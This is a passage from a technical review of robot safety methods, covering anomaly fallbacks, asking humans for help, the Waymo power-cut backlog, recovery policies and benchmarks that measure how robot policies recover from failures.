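These simulations assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds, based on another group's measurements of GPT-4. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay from their own drone computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s, the average speed in the simulated example, covers 47 m in 18.9 seconds. It would need a place to hover, one of the prepared fallbacks in the hardware test. Newer models may answer faster, but the designer still needs a reliable upper limit on the delay. Sinha and colleagues leave open what AESOP should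 do if the answer comes too late.

### Reasoning before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which does most of the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. An engineer first writes general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks suitable roofs in the camera image, and the system stores their positions.

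A second model lists dangers that the surroundings might contain, such as high temperatures or people nearby. FORTRESS turns each danger into an embedding and sets a distance threshold around it that nearly all descriptions of safe scenes fall outside. A place is forbidden if the description of its surroundings falls within the threshold. The combination of objects matters because a person and a ladder are each harmless to a walking robot, but a person standing on a ladder could be injured if the robot came too close.

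When the alarm sounds, FORTRESS plans a path to one of the stored goals that avoids both obstacles and forbidden places. It scores a path by its worst point, as a safety value does. If no safe path to that goal exists, it tries another.

The two systems spend their time as follows. The researchers used different onboard computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Step | System | When | Average time |
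|---|---|---|---|
| List objects and check for anomalies | AESOP | At every step | 0.05 s |
| Choose a fallback with GPT-3.5 Turbo | AESOP | After the alarm | 3.1 s |
| Choose a fallback with GPT-4 | AESOP | After the alarm | 18.9 s |
| Find possible landing places | FORTRESS | In advance | 5.8 s |
| List possible dangers | FORTRESS | In advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s |
| Judge whether a place is dangerous | FORTRESS | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
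| Plan a path | FORTRESS | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. An adapted version of AESOP sometimes flew close to fire engines or people on roofs, because its planner avoided only collisions. Another system kept 4 m away from every object and often found no path. Ganai and colleagues adapted both of these systems themselves, since neither was designed for this task.

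FORTRESS can only plan for goals that stay still. It cannot yet plan a fallback such as merging into another lane of moving traffic, which a car on a motorway might need to do to reach the shoulder.

### When the reasoning model is wrong

Both systems rely on language models, which can make mistakes. AESOP limits the damage by never letting the model steer the drone and by letting it choose only from prepared fallbacks that the drone can reach. If the model diverts the drone unnecessarily, the usual result is a late parcel.

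The more serious mistake is to judge a real danger harmless, because the drone then resumes its task. In a text-based test with scenes an air taxi might encounter, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognised 89% of dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of harmless ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 82% and 28%. The models only had to choose between continuing and falling back, so the test does not measure how often they would pick the right fallback. The perfect score in the simulation doesn't measure this either, because it counts only whether the drone reached the region the model had chosen.

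FORTRESS checks the vision-language model's suggestions with a separate calculation. The model sometimes marked landing spots near people or cars, and the planner can reject these when the area around them counts as forbidden. This check also makes mistakes. With ten listed dangers and the best embedding model for each dataset, its balanced accuracy was 97% for boats and 90% for both cars and a walking robot on a building site. But the embedding model that scored 97% on boats scored only 73% on the walking robot, so a designer would have to test several on data from their own robot.

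Asking a reasoning model directly is slower but can detect more dangers. On the walking robot's data, OpenAI's o4-mini recognised every dangerous scene, while FORTRESS with its best embedding model recognised 82%. But o4-mini rejected 30% of safe scenes, compared with 2% for FORTRESS, and a robot that rejects too many places may have nowhere left to go.

Neither safeguard helps much if the object detector fails. In AESOP's hardware test, the fast check and the larger language model both worked from the same detector's list of objects, so if the detector had missed a fire, neither could have responded to it. FORTRESS also needs a detector to describe the surroundings of each place, although its vision-language model receives the camera image directly. A fallback chosen this way still depends partly on the robot's perception, even if the robot can carry it out without a camera.

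### Asking for help

A robot can also ask a person what to do. It has to ask often enough to avoid acting on wrong guesses, but not so often that it saves the person no work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, which uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. KnowNo keeps the options whose confidence reaches a calibrated threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

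If the threshold is 0.2 and the robot's confidence is 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks for help. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl, the robot's confidence in that option might have been 0.9, and it would have gone ahead without asking.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold using the model's confidence in the right answer in 400 scenarios. For a success rate of 85%, the right answer must stay among the options in at least 85% of new scenarios. They calibrate slightly more strictly than this so that the 85% level holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. They treat a task with several steps as one scenario and use the lowest confidence that the model gave to a right answer at any step.

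Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds even if the scores are useless. If a model always gave each of the five options a confidence of 0.2, the robot would ask a person for the answer every time. With a better model, the robot asks less often. In tests with 2023 language models, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

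The guarantee requires the usual condition that new scenarios resemble the calibration ones. It also requires that the person always chooses correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The person also has to be available. A kitchen robot can wait where it is until someone answers, but a vehicle in traffic needs a safe place to wait, and thousands of vehicles may need answers from the same few people.

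### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopping mid-ride and disrupting traffic. Videos showed several stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

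The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with unpowered traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also send a request for a person to confirm that it has made the safest choice, and the power cut caused a surge in these requests. The backlog delayed some replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. This is Waymo's own explanation, and its statement does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

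An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average, which makes 10 requests a minute. Twenty helpers who need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, requests will almost never exceed 40 in a minute, so the helpers seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

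Suppose a power cut then makes every car request help six times as often. The helpers now receive 60 requests a minute, and the queue grows. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 667 cars are still driving, because together they make 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can handle. The other 333 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped, and each waits about eight minutes. To avoid a lasting queue, the company would need more than 30 helpers, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

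Calibrating more carefully when each car asks for help would not prevent this. A method like KnowNo limits how often one robot acts wrongly, but not how many robots ask for help at the same moment. A power cut changes the scenarios for all the cars at once.

A stopped car can also stop other cars' fallback plans from working. Hundreds of stopped cars can block fire engines and the route to the kerb. A comment published by Stanford University's internet law centre, CIS, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers treat each car as a separate case.

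When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed by Sunday evening (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was new, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts.

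The update should reduce requests in the next power cut, but a flood or a failure of the mobile network could cause another surge. A fleet could prepare for unforeseen causes by grouping similar requests, so that one person's answer serves many cars. Each car also needs a rule for when no answer comes, such as pulling over after a set time, and the rule has to work when hundreds of cars apply it on the same streets.

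## Getting back to the task after a deviation

A filter or fallback can prevent an accident but leave the task unfinished. In Cao and Bansal's vase test, the filter moved the arm away from the vase, but the task policy had never learned to continue from there. This hand-back problem arises because a safety policy chooses where to move the robot based on safety, and the task policy may have no training data for that place.

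Many task policies learn by behaviour cloning, copying what a demonstrator did in each situation. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few corrections. After a small error, the policy faces a situation slightly unlike its training data, makes a larger error and moves further from that data. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip and the policy can never recover, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of 100-step runs finish. If it can recover from nine slips in ten, about 90% finish.

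An intervention can cause the same problem as a slip, because it also moves the robot to an unfamiliar place. The filter returns control as soon as the task policy proposes an action that passes. If the policy then steers the robot toward the vase again, the filter intervenes again, and the two can alternate until time runs out.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, counts an unrecoverable task state as a safety failure, alongside injury and damage. It also describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature.

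### Moving back towards the demonstrations

One remedy is to move the robot back to where the task policy has data. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti et al., 2022) does this for a robot arm that picks up a small plastic cylinder and drops it into a larger one. The method estimates the density of gripper positions in the demonstrations. A recovery policy then moves the gripper along the gradient of this density, the direction in which it increases fastest.

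The robot has only a camera image, and a direction in the space of images is not a movement. The researchers therefore train an encoder E to satisfy

E(s') = E(s) + a

where s is an image, a is a movement of the gripper and s' is the image after it. If the gripper moves 2 cm to the left, the encoded point also moves 2 cm to the left. The encoding has just three numbers, which follow the gripper's position, so a gradient computed there is already a movement command.

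Whether a position is familiar also depends on the stage of the task. A gripper above the larger cylinder is in a familiar position if it is holding the small one, but not if it is empty. The density network therefore receives the gripper's state and the first image of the run, which shows where the small cylinder stands. The robot executes a weighted average of the task policy's and recovery policy's actions, with more weight on the task policy as the density rises.

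With 120 demonstrations, the task policy alone completed 25% of 20 trials, and adding recovery raised this to 55%. In another test, the researchers pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start, with the cylinder placed where the task policy could normally succeed. Recovery raised the success rate from 10% to 70%. When the task was to push the cylinder instead of lifting it, the rate rose only from 20% to 25%, which is too little to show a benefit.

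This method can bring the gripper back from positions that appear in no demonstration, but it relies on the rest of the scene staying the same. The density depends on the first image, so if the gripper knocks the cylinder aside, the density still describes the cylinder's old position. The density also contains no information about obstacles, so the gripper could hit one on the way back. The encoder handles only translations of the gripper, and Reichlin and colleagues leave rotations for future work.

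Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, bring the object back instead of the gripper. Their method works as follows:

1. A pose estimator finds the object in the camera image. The program attaches several imaginary points to it, called keypoints, whose positions together give the object's location and orientation.
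2. A density model of the keypoints' positions in the demonstrations gives the direction in which the object should move.
3. An "inverse policy" turns the desired motion of the object into robot actions.
4. When the density rises above a threshold, the task policy takes over.

The density's gradient gives a good direction for moving the object, but its length is a poor guide to speed. Suppose an object's positions in the demonstrations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The curve's slope is more than 30,000 times smaller at 10 cm from the centre than at 2 cm, so if speed were proportional to slope, the object would barely move when it was furthest from the data. Gao and colleagues keep the gradient's direction and rescale its length so that a distant object moves faster.

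The inverse policy learns only from the original demonstrations, but it has to act in places they don't cover. It can do this because each short stretch of a demonstration is expressed relative to the object's position when that stretch begins. Pushing a block 5 cm forwards therefore has the same representation on either side of the table.

In a simulated task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target. All the demonstrations started on the left, but the tests started on the right. The task policy succeeded in 10% of 30 tests alone and 93% with recovery. The success rate rose from 0% to 80% for putting a square nut on a peg in simulation, and from 0% to 70% for a real arm placing a bottle on a plate. In the bottle task, the task policy alone succeeded in only 60% of trials in the familiar area. Gao and colleagues suggest that recovery helps there too, by moving the object to where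 the demonstrations are densest.

The robot can also learn from its recoveries. For each simulated task, the researchers recorded recoveries from 100 unfamiliar starts and trained the task policy further on them. Running without any recovery method, the new policy succeeded from 80% of unfamiliar starts with the T-shaped block and 76% with the nut. It did no worse than before from familiar starts.

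This approach can handle a known object in a new place. It needs a model of the object and a correct estimate of its pose, and the object must be rigid, which excludes towels and spills. A familiar pose also doesn't guarantee a familiar image. For example, moving the bottle back doesn't remove a shadow that a lamp has cast over the table. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the density of object positions is only a proxy for what the task policy receives from the camera.

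### Steering before the robot drifts away

Returning to the task is harder when a robot hand is turning a pen between its fingers, because the hand may be unable to bring the pen back once it slips. Some methods therefore adjust the task policy's actions while the situation is still familiar.

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) trains two networks. A diffusion policy learns only from expert demonstrations. A dynamics model, trained on both the demonstrations and the policy's own imperfect runs, learns to predict future latent states. Because only the dynamics model trains on the imperfect runs, it can learn where mistakes lead without the policy learning to copy them. During operation, the method uses the predictions to adjust the policy's actions so that future latent states stay close to those of the experts. The method needs no human corrections, but it depends on accurate predictions.

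Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, avoid predicting future states and learn a value for each action instead. They start with a task policy that they do not change and an anomaly score U, the same observation score that Xu and colleagues use in FAIL-Detect. Each step earns the reward

r = −(log U(s') − μ_U)/σ_U + (r_task − μ_task)/σ_task

where s' is the observation after the action, and r_task is 0 if the task is in a successful state and −1 otherwise. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from runs of the unsteered policy, and they put both terms on a similar scale.

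The task term is sparse because it changes only on success, while the anomaly term is dense because it gives information at every step. Suppose log U has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fifth of all steps are in a successful state. The task term is then +2 for a successful step and −0.5 for any other step. If an action leads to an observation with log U = 4, the anomaly term adds −2.

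GUARD steers by a Q-function learned from this reward. The Q-function estimates the sum of all future rewards after an action, discounting each later step by a further factor of 0.99. Suppose a hand can hold a pen firmly or loosely, and both grips are equally common in the demonstrations, so they have the same anomaly score. If the loose grip usually leads to a slip ten steps later, with a penalty of −3, its Q-value is lower by 3 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 2.7. The hand can therefore tighten its grip before the pen starts to slip, which is when the anomaly score would first change.

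The task policy uses flow matching and refines each action in ten small steps. At each one, GUARD adds a push towards actions with a higher value:

new action = action + Δ × (policy's refinement + λ × gradient of L)

Here Δ is the size of the refinement step and λ is the strength of the steering. L is the average of five Q-functions minus half their standard deviation, so an action scores lower when they disagree about it. An action with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 4.5, while one with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4 scores only 4.

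Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four tasks for a simulated robot hand: moving an object, turning a pen, hammering and opening a door. In the perturbed condition, they added random noise to the actions. DynaGuide, an earlier method, uses a dynamics model to steer towards desired outcomes.

| Steering method | Success, normal | Success, perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 41% |
| Q-function with the task reward only | 66% | 50% |
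| Latent Policy Barrier | 64% | 47% |
| Instantaneous anomaly score | 72% | 52% |
| DynaGuide | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

The best evidence for the anomaly term is the comparison with the Q-function that used only the task reward. With the same amount of data, GUARD succeeded 30 percentage points more often in both conditions. The comparison with the instantaneous score doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because that method learned only from demonstrations, while GUARD also had a task reward and 4,400 episodes of practice.

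Two results differ from the pattern in the averages. With noise, the Q-function trained on the task reward alone did slightly better than GUARD at turning the pen (62% against 60%). In the noisy object-moving task, GUARD's successful runs had a much higher anomaly score than the unsteered policy's (62 against 25). GUARD also succeeded far more often on that task, so its average may include difficult runs that the unsteered policy failed.

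GUARD's success rate also depends on the anomaly score. On the door task, it succeeded in 95% of runs with the observation score and 91% with ensemble disagreement, but only 61% with a dynamics model's prediction error. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor result to prediction error rising wherever the model is inaccurate, even in familiar states. Cao and Bansal's filter got its warning on the fast patch from prediction error, so a signal that works well as an alarm can still work poorly for steering.

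Training GUARD needs no labelled failures, but its practice runs must include the kinds of drift it is supposed to prevent. The researchers trained GUARD entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real robot hand with a screwdriver, running 20 trials per task. Success rose from 20% to 60% for continuous rotation and from 70% to 95% for turning the screwdriver upright below the palm. With the palm facing up, success fell from 30% to 10%, and drops rose from one trial to four. During this movement, the real screwdriver often rotated in a way it rarely had in simulation, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the Q-function therefore could not predict the rotation.

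GUARD also isn't a safety filter. It adds up rewards over time, so the expected reward for finishing the task can outweigh a short stretch of anomalous states.

### Learning recovery as a separate skill

If a failure has changed the scene, steering the next action may not help. For example, a pencil stuck across the rim of a box stays there until the robot moves it, and normal demonstrations never show how to do that. The robot then needs to learn the correction.

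Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an early example of a separate recovery controller. One part of the system pursues the task reward and another handles the constraints, so neither part has to trade off reward against constraints. This is close to the division between a task policy and a safety policy. It leaves open the problem of handing control back to the task policy, because a robot can satisfy the constraints and still be in a state from which it can't finish the task. A later method, RecoveryChaining, learns to return to states from which the ordinary controllers can complete the task, according to *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

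Two other methods that Liu and colleagues describe use language models. RACER gives language guidance to a single policy that performs both the task and the recovery. This avoids a handover between two networks, but one network has to learn both skills. FailSafe generates corrective actions, verifies them and uses them to train a vision-language model that assists a vision-language-action policy.

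Generated corrections are easier to produce than staged accidents, but they cover only failures that the generator can produce. A learned world model could produce thousands of corrections without a robot, but some might be like the imagined escapes that made LatentSafe cause more failures than it prevented in one of Seo and colleagues' tests. Someone would have to test the corrections outside that model, in a physics simulator or on a robot, before training on them.

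*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of RACER on new tasks. In 60 simulated trials of sorting vegetables, throwing away cans and packing a toolbox, RACER succeeded 26 times and an ordinary fine-tuned policy 22 times. Hu and colleagues' own method succeeded 40 times, but they ran the comparison themselves.

### Diagnosing the failure with a vision-language model

Hu and colleagues use a vision-language model to decide what the robot should learn from each failure. They run the task policy in simulation and give the failed runs to the model, which fills in a form with the kind of failure, the stage of the task, the objects involved, its confidence and a choice of reward components. An ordinary program checks the form and builds the reward from a small library of components for approaching, grasping, placing and closing. The model never writes rewards or movements,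 so it cannot introduce a faulty reward formula.

Most components measure progress towards a goal. For placing, the basic quantity is

φ = 1 − (distance now / distance at the start)

and the robot earns the change in φ at each step. If a piece of broccoli lies 40 cm from its dish and the robot moves it to 30 cm, φ rises from 0 to 0.25 and the robot earns 0.25. Moving it back costs 0.25, so the robot gains nothing by moving it to and fro.

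With this reward alone, the robot could learn to shove the broccoli across the table. The program therefore adds gates, which turn on a reward component only when its precondition holds. The placing reward stays at zero until the robot has grasped the object. In simulation, the task policy alone succeeded in 37% of trials. Rewards chosen for the failure raised this to 48%, and adding the gates raised it to 67%.

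Each kind of failure has its own residual policy, trained with reinforcement learning. This policy outputs a small correction that the robot adds to the task policy's action. During operation, the vision-language model receives five images taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognises a known failure with enough confidence, the system switches on the matching residual policy. The system reacts too slowly to catch a falling can, but it can deal with one that is already on the floor.

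On a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base, recovery raised the success rate over the three tasks from 27% to 62%. The researchers then replaced the pumpkin with a tomato, the usual cans with taller ones and a cable with tape. The task policy succeeded in 10.0% of 60 trials alone and 53.3% with recovery. These trials changed the objects but kept familiar kinds of failure, such as a dropped item or an open lid. When a failure fits no category in the catalogue, the system attempts no recovery and the task policy continues. To add a category, the researchers have to reproduce the failure in simulation and train another policy.

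Recovery also requires a correct diagnosis. The model correctly classified 84.6% of 117 failures during real runs. Its only options were the known failures of the current task, so the test doesn't show how often it would recognise that a failure is new. If the model mistakes a new failure for a known one, the robot may apply the wrong correction.

A correct description of the scene may also miss the cause of the failure. If a worn gripper keeps dropping cans, the images show a can on the floor each time, so the robot could keep picking it up and dropping it indefinitely.

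### Checking before handing back

Liu and colleagues' system, Recova, explicitly checks for the hand-back problem. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) first builds a simulated copy of the robot's workstation, where it attempts the task, diagnoses its failures and develops corrections. Each correction has a short instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down". The successful runs train a task policy, and the corrections train a separate recovery policy that follows these instructions.

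On the real robot, a vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the work. The steps are as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the monitor compares recent images with the initial scene to decide whether to intervene.
2. If the task policy has merely stalled and the scene is intact, a person demonstrates the task. If something is out of place, the monitor names a recovery instruction.
3. If the recovery policy has learned that instruction, it gets up to 50 seconds to restore the scene.
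4. The monitor checks the result against the initial images. Objects may be in different places, as long as the task can start again.
5. If the scene passes, the arm returns to its home position and the task policy begins a new attempt. Otherwise, a person demonstrates the recovery.

Before handing back control, Recova resets the scene and also returns the arm to its home position, because the task policy normally starts there. A switching filter would hand back control in mid-movement. The drawback of Recova is that its monitor takes about five seconds to check whether to intervene, and the task policy keeps moving during each check.

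The researchers tested two-armed robots on four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. The original task policy succeeded in 19 of 80 trials. Further training with DAgger, a method that collects demonstrations in the situations the robot actually gets into, raised this to 62. Switching on the recovery policy raised it to 70.

The recovery policy may matter more than it appears to here, because further training came first and had already removed many failures. Still, the result suggests that training the task policy on data from the states where it must resume is a good way to solve the hand-back problem. Gao and colleagues' policy also improved when it trained on its own recoveries.

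Recova succeeded in 79% and 65% of runs on two simulated benchmarks, compared with 72% and 38% for the best published alternatives. In these tests, a recovery program took over when the task policy stalled or ran out of time. Because the recovery program could finish the task itself, these success rates don't measure whether a task policy can resume after a recovery.

When Recova encounters an entirely new failure, the monitor identifies the missing correction, a person demonstrates it, and the recovery policy learns it for the next round. In one task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as about one in three. The method also requires a person nearby, although one operator could supervise four robots at once.

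The final check has the same weakness as the first diagnosis, because both rely on camera images. A cracked tile that stands upright could pass as restored. If the monitor wrongly accepts a scene, the task policy starts again from a state that may be no better than before.

### When there is no way back

All of these methods assume that some sequence of actions leads back to a state from which the robot can finish the task. A robot that knocks over a cup of wine can set the cup upright, but it can't put the wine back. After a glass breaks, a density model can still give a direction towards the demonstrations, because it can compute one from the positions of the pieces. The robot needs to recognise that the task has become impossible, so that it can stop safely or call someone.

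A recovery can itself be dangerous. If a gripper is touching a tower that has started to lean, pulling back to a familiar position may bring it down. A positive safety value means only that the robot can avoid failure by some route. To recover safely, the robot needs a single route that both avoids failure and ends in a state from which the task policy can continue.

A safety filter could check each recovery action, but it may block actions the robot needs to recover. A robot that needs to recover is often in an unfamiliar state, where a filter like UNISafe is likely to halt it unless the filter's training and calibration data include recovery movements. Reichlin, Gao, Gupta, Hu, Liu and their colleagues tested recovery without such a filter, so their experiments do not show how often one would prevent recovery.

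## Testing whether a robot policy can recover

Most tests of a robot policy start with every object in its proper place. The success rate then depends on both how often the policy goes wrong and how well it recovers. Suppose one policy goes wrong in 1% of runs and never recovers, while another goes wrong in 20% and recovers in 95% of those. Both succeed in 99% of runs. If a slippery table then makes both go wrong in half of their runs, the first will succeed in 50% of runs and the second in 97.5%.

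To measure recovery separately, a tester has to put the robot into a bad state and let the policy continue from there. For a fair comparison, every policy has to start from the same bad state.

### Creating the bad state

One way to test recovery is to replay a run that went wrong. The tester resets the simulator, executes the recorded actions up to a chosen moment and then hands control to the policy under test. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this method in *RoboRecover* with two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO for a single arm and RoboTwin for two arms. Small differences can matter when a gripper is touching an object, so they keep a scenario only if the replay brings the gripper and the objects to within 2 mm of their recorded positions and the camera images are almost identical.

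The replayed actions come from three sources. Some come from failed runs by ordinary policies. Others come from runs in which the researchers added random errors to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps, then let the policy continue undisturbed. For situations that rarely came up, a person steered the simulated arm into trouble and then completed the task to prove that recovery was possible.

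Other benchmarks create the bad state differently:

- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, load a saved simulator state from a failed run. They then shift the loose objects by up to 2 cm and start the gripper either open or closed.
- Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, introduce FRBench, which overrides the robot's controls. The gripper closes too early, lets go while lifting, or grasps at the wrong position or angle. Scoring starts only after a check that the error has actually happened, so a policy gets no credit for a good approach.
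- Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, introduce FSR-Bench. They measure how far objects are out of place when several policies fail, draw new errors from the same distribution and let the simulated physics run on. Each test therefore starts from a new state instead of a copy of an old failure.

None of this can be done exactly on a real robot, because someone has to stage the failure by hand. In FRBench's real-robot tests, a person moved an object, got in the way of the arms or made something slip at a stage chosen in advance. The evaluation was blind, which helps because a tester who knows which policy is running might push more gently.

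### What RoboRecover found

RoboRecover has 1,000 scenarios for each set of tasks, of which 800 are for training and 200 for testing. Three people labelled each scenario by the stage the robot must resume (approach, contact, move or place) and by the type of deviation:

- Wrong target: the robot is dealing with the wrong object or place.
- Wrong pose: the robot and the object are badly positioned relative to each other.
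- Stage rollback: the robot has lost a grasp or other progress.
- Scene change: earlier actions have altered the scene, so the original plan no longer fits.

The policy starts without any memory of the replayed actions and must complete the original task. These are the results on LIBERO:

| Policy | Success from a clean start | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
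| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM ranked first from a clean start and fourth at recovery, and π0.5 ranked the other way round. The 95% interval for the recovery rate, the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well, is about 59–70% for π0.5 and 42–55% for UnifoLM, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On RoboTwin, the best policy fell from 83.75% to 59.50%, while π0.5 fell only from 34.50% to 32.60%.

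The size of these drops depends on how the researchers chose the scenarios. They rejected any moment from which the original run soon got back on course. Four reference policies then attempted each remaining scenario five times, and the researchers kept a scenario only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. UnifoLM's 48% therefore applies only to these selected scenarios and doesn't mean it recovers from about half of its mistakes. Comparisons between policies on the same scenarios are more informative than the rates themselves.

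Tests that change the starting conditions don't measure recovery either. LIBERO-Plus alters conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and layout before the run begins. Of four policies that have published LIBERO-Plus scores and also appear in RoboRecover, Fast-WAM had the lowest LIBERO-Plus score but was second-best at recovery.

Recovery also varied with the kind of problem. On RoboTwin, the LingBot-VA policy recovered in 86% of the scenarios with a wrong pose during the approach, but in only 22% of those with a wrong pose during placing. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of those placing scenarios. LingBot-VA had the best overall recovery rate, but Fast-WAM led by 2.4 percentage points when the nine combinations of stage and problem type in the test counted equally. That lead depends on a single scenario. One combination has only four scenarios, of which Fast-WAM recovered in three and LingBot-VA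 in two, and the extra success adds 2.8 points to Fast-WAM's average.

### Recovering from another policy's failures

Each RoboTwin scenario comes from a failed run by one of four policies, so Li and colleagues could compare each of the four with five other policies on its own failures. Each policy recovered in 15–20% of the scenarios drawn from its own failures, while the best of the other five recovered in 58–70% of them.

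This doesn't show that the four policies are bad at recovery, because each was tested on scenarios chosen from its own past failures. Suppose two equally good policies, A and B, face 100 deviations. Each has a 90% chance of recovering in half of them and a 10% chance in the other half, and the deviations that are easy for A are unrelated to those that are easy for B. On average, A fails 5 times in its easy half and 45 times in its hard half. If a tester builds a benchmark from those 50 failures and runs both policies on it, A will recover in an average of 5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1 = 9 of them, or 18%, and B in 25, or 50%. The gap of 32 percentage points is due entirely to how the scenarios were selected.

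The real results look much like this. The five other policies recovered, on average, in 45% to 56% of cases, depending on whose failures they faced. The higher figures of 58–70% come from picking the best of the five after the test, which favours lucky results. Selection could therefore explain most or possibly all of the gap. The results for individual pairs also fit this explanation, because each policy looks better than the other when tested on the other's failures. X-VLA recovered in 18% of its own failures and 67% of π0.5's, while π0.5 recovered in 15% of its own and 48% of X-VLA's.

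If every recovery in the example were a coin toss, A would succeed in half of its old failures on a second attempt. The lower rate of 15–20% suggests that a policy tends to fail again from the same state, so retrying is a poor recovery plan. Switching to a different policy could work better.

Li and colleagues also calculate that if the robot always used the best of the six policies for each scenario, its recovery rate would be 95.6% on RoboTwin and 91.8% on LIBERO. They note that no robot could make this choice, since it relies on the test results. The calculation also counts lucky successes. If six policies each had one attempt and succeeded at random half the time, together they would score 98%.

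### Going back or correcting course

Li and colleagues used the training scenarios to develop two ways of helping π0.5 on LIBERO. "Reversion" starts the policy 30 steps before the recovery point. "Correction" hands control to a separate controller for 30 steps, then back to π0.5. They trained this controller on other policies' successful recoveries from scenarios where π0.5 usually failed.

In another version of each method, the intervention is triggered by a monitor, a vision-language model trained to classify images as coming from before or after the recovery point. π0.5 runs normally until the monitor's first alarm, and the intervention happens only once.

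| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Reversion at the monitor's first alarm | 77.0% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Correction at the monitor's first alarm | 75.5% |

Reversion looks better here than it would on a real robot, because the simulator returns both the arm and the objects to their earlier positions. Backing a real arm away from a fallen cup would leave the cup on its side. The result is therefore stronger evidence for raising the alarm earlier than for moving backwards after a late alarm.

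Correction leaves the scene unchanged, so a real robot could use it. But it requires another policy that can already recover from similar states.

All the test runs had already gone wrong when the monitor started, so the results don't show how often it would interrupt a run that was going well. A similar monitor for RoboTwin wrongly flagged about 13% of validation images from before the recovery point, which is a lot when a single alarm triggers an intervention.

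In a small additional test, a person took over the simulated arm at the recovery point and succeeded in 82% of 50 scenarios, so some of these "recoverable" states are hard to recover from even with human control.

### Performance before and after a failure

LIBERO-Recover sorts 2,178 scenarios into four levels by what the robot must do to recover. At the easiest level, it only has to repeat the failed action. At the second, it must adapt the action, for example by grasping from another angle. At the third, it must first reposition a displaced object, and at the hardest, it must remove an obstruction elsewhere in the scene. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, the policy OpenVLA-OFT recovered in 56.9%, 30.8%, 8.9% and 3.9% of attempts, from the easiest level to the hardest. On LIBERO-100, which includes longer tasks, all six policies scored zero at the hardest level.

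One cause is that policies often don't check whether an action worked. In one recorded run, the robot missed a bowl but carried its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl.

Liu and colleagues also divide runs into the parts before, during and after a failure. Average success across the six policies fell from 38.3% before the failure to 5.0% after it on the LIBERO-Object suite, and from 26.2% to 0.3% on LIBERO-100. The LIBERO-Object drop is not comparable with UnifoLM's drop from 98.83% to 48.00% in RoboRecover, because the 38.3% is not a clean-start success rate. OpenVLA-OFT's clean-start success rate on LIBERO-Object was 98.4%.

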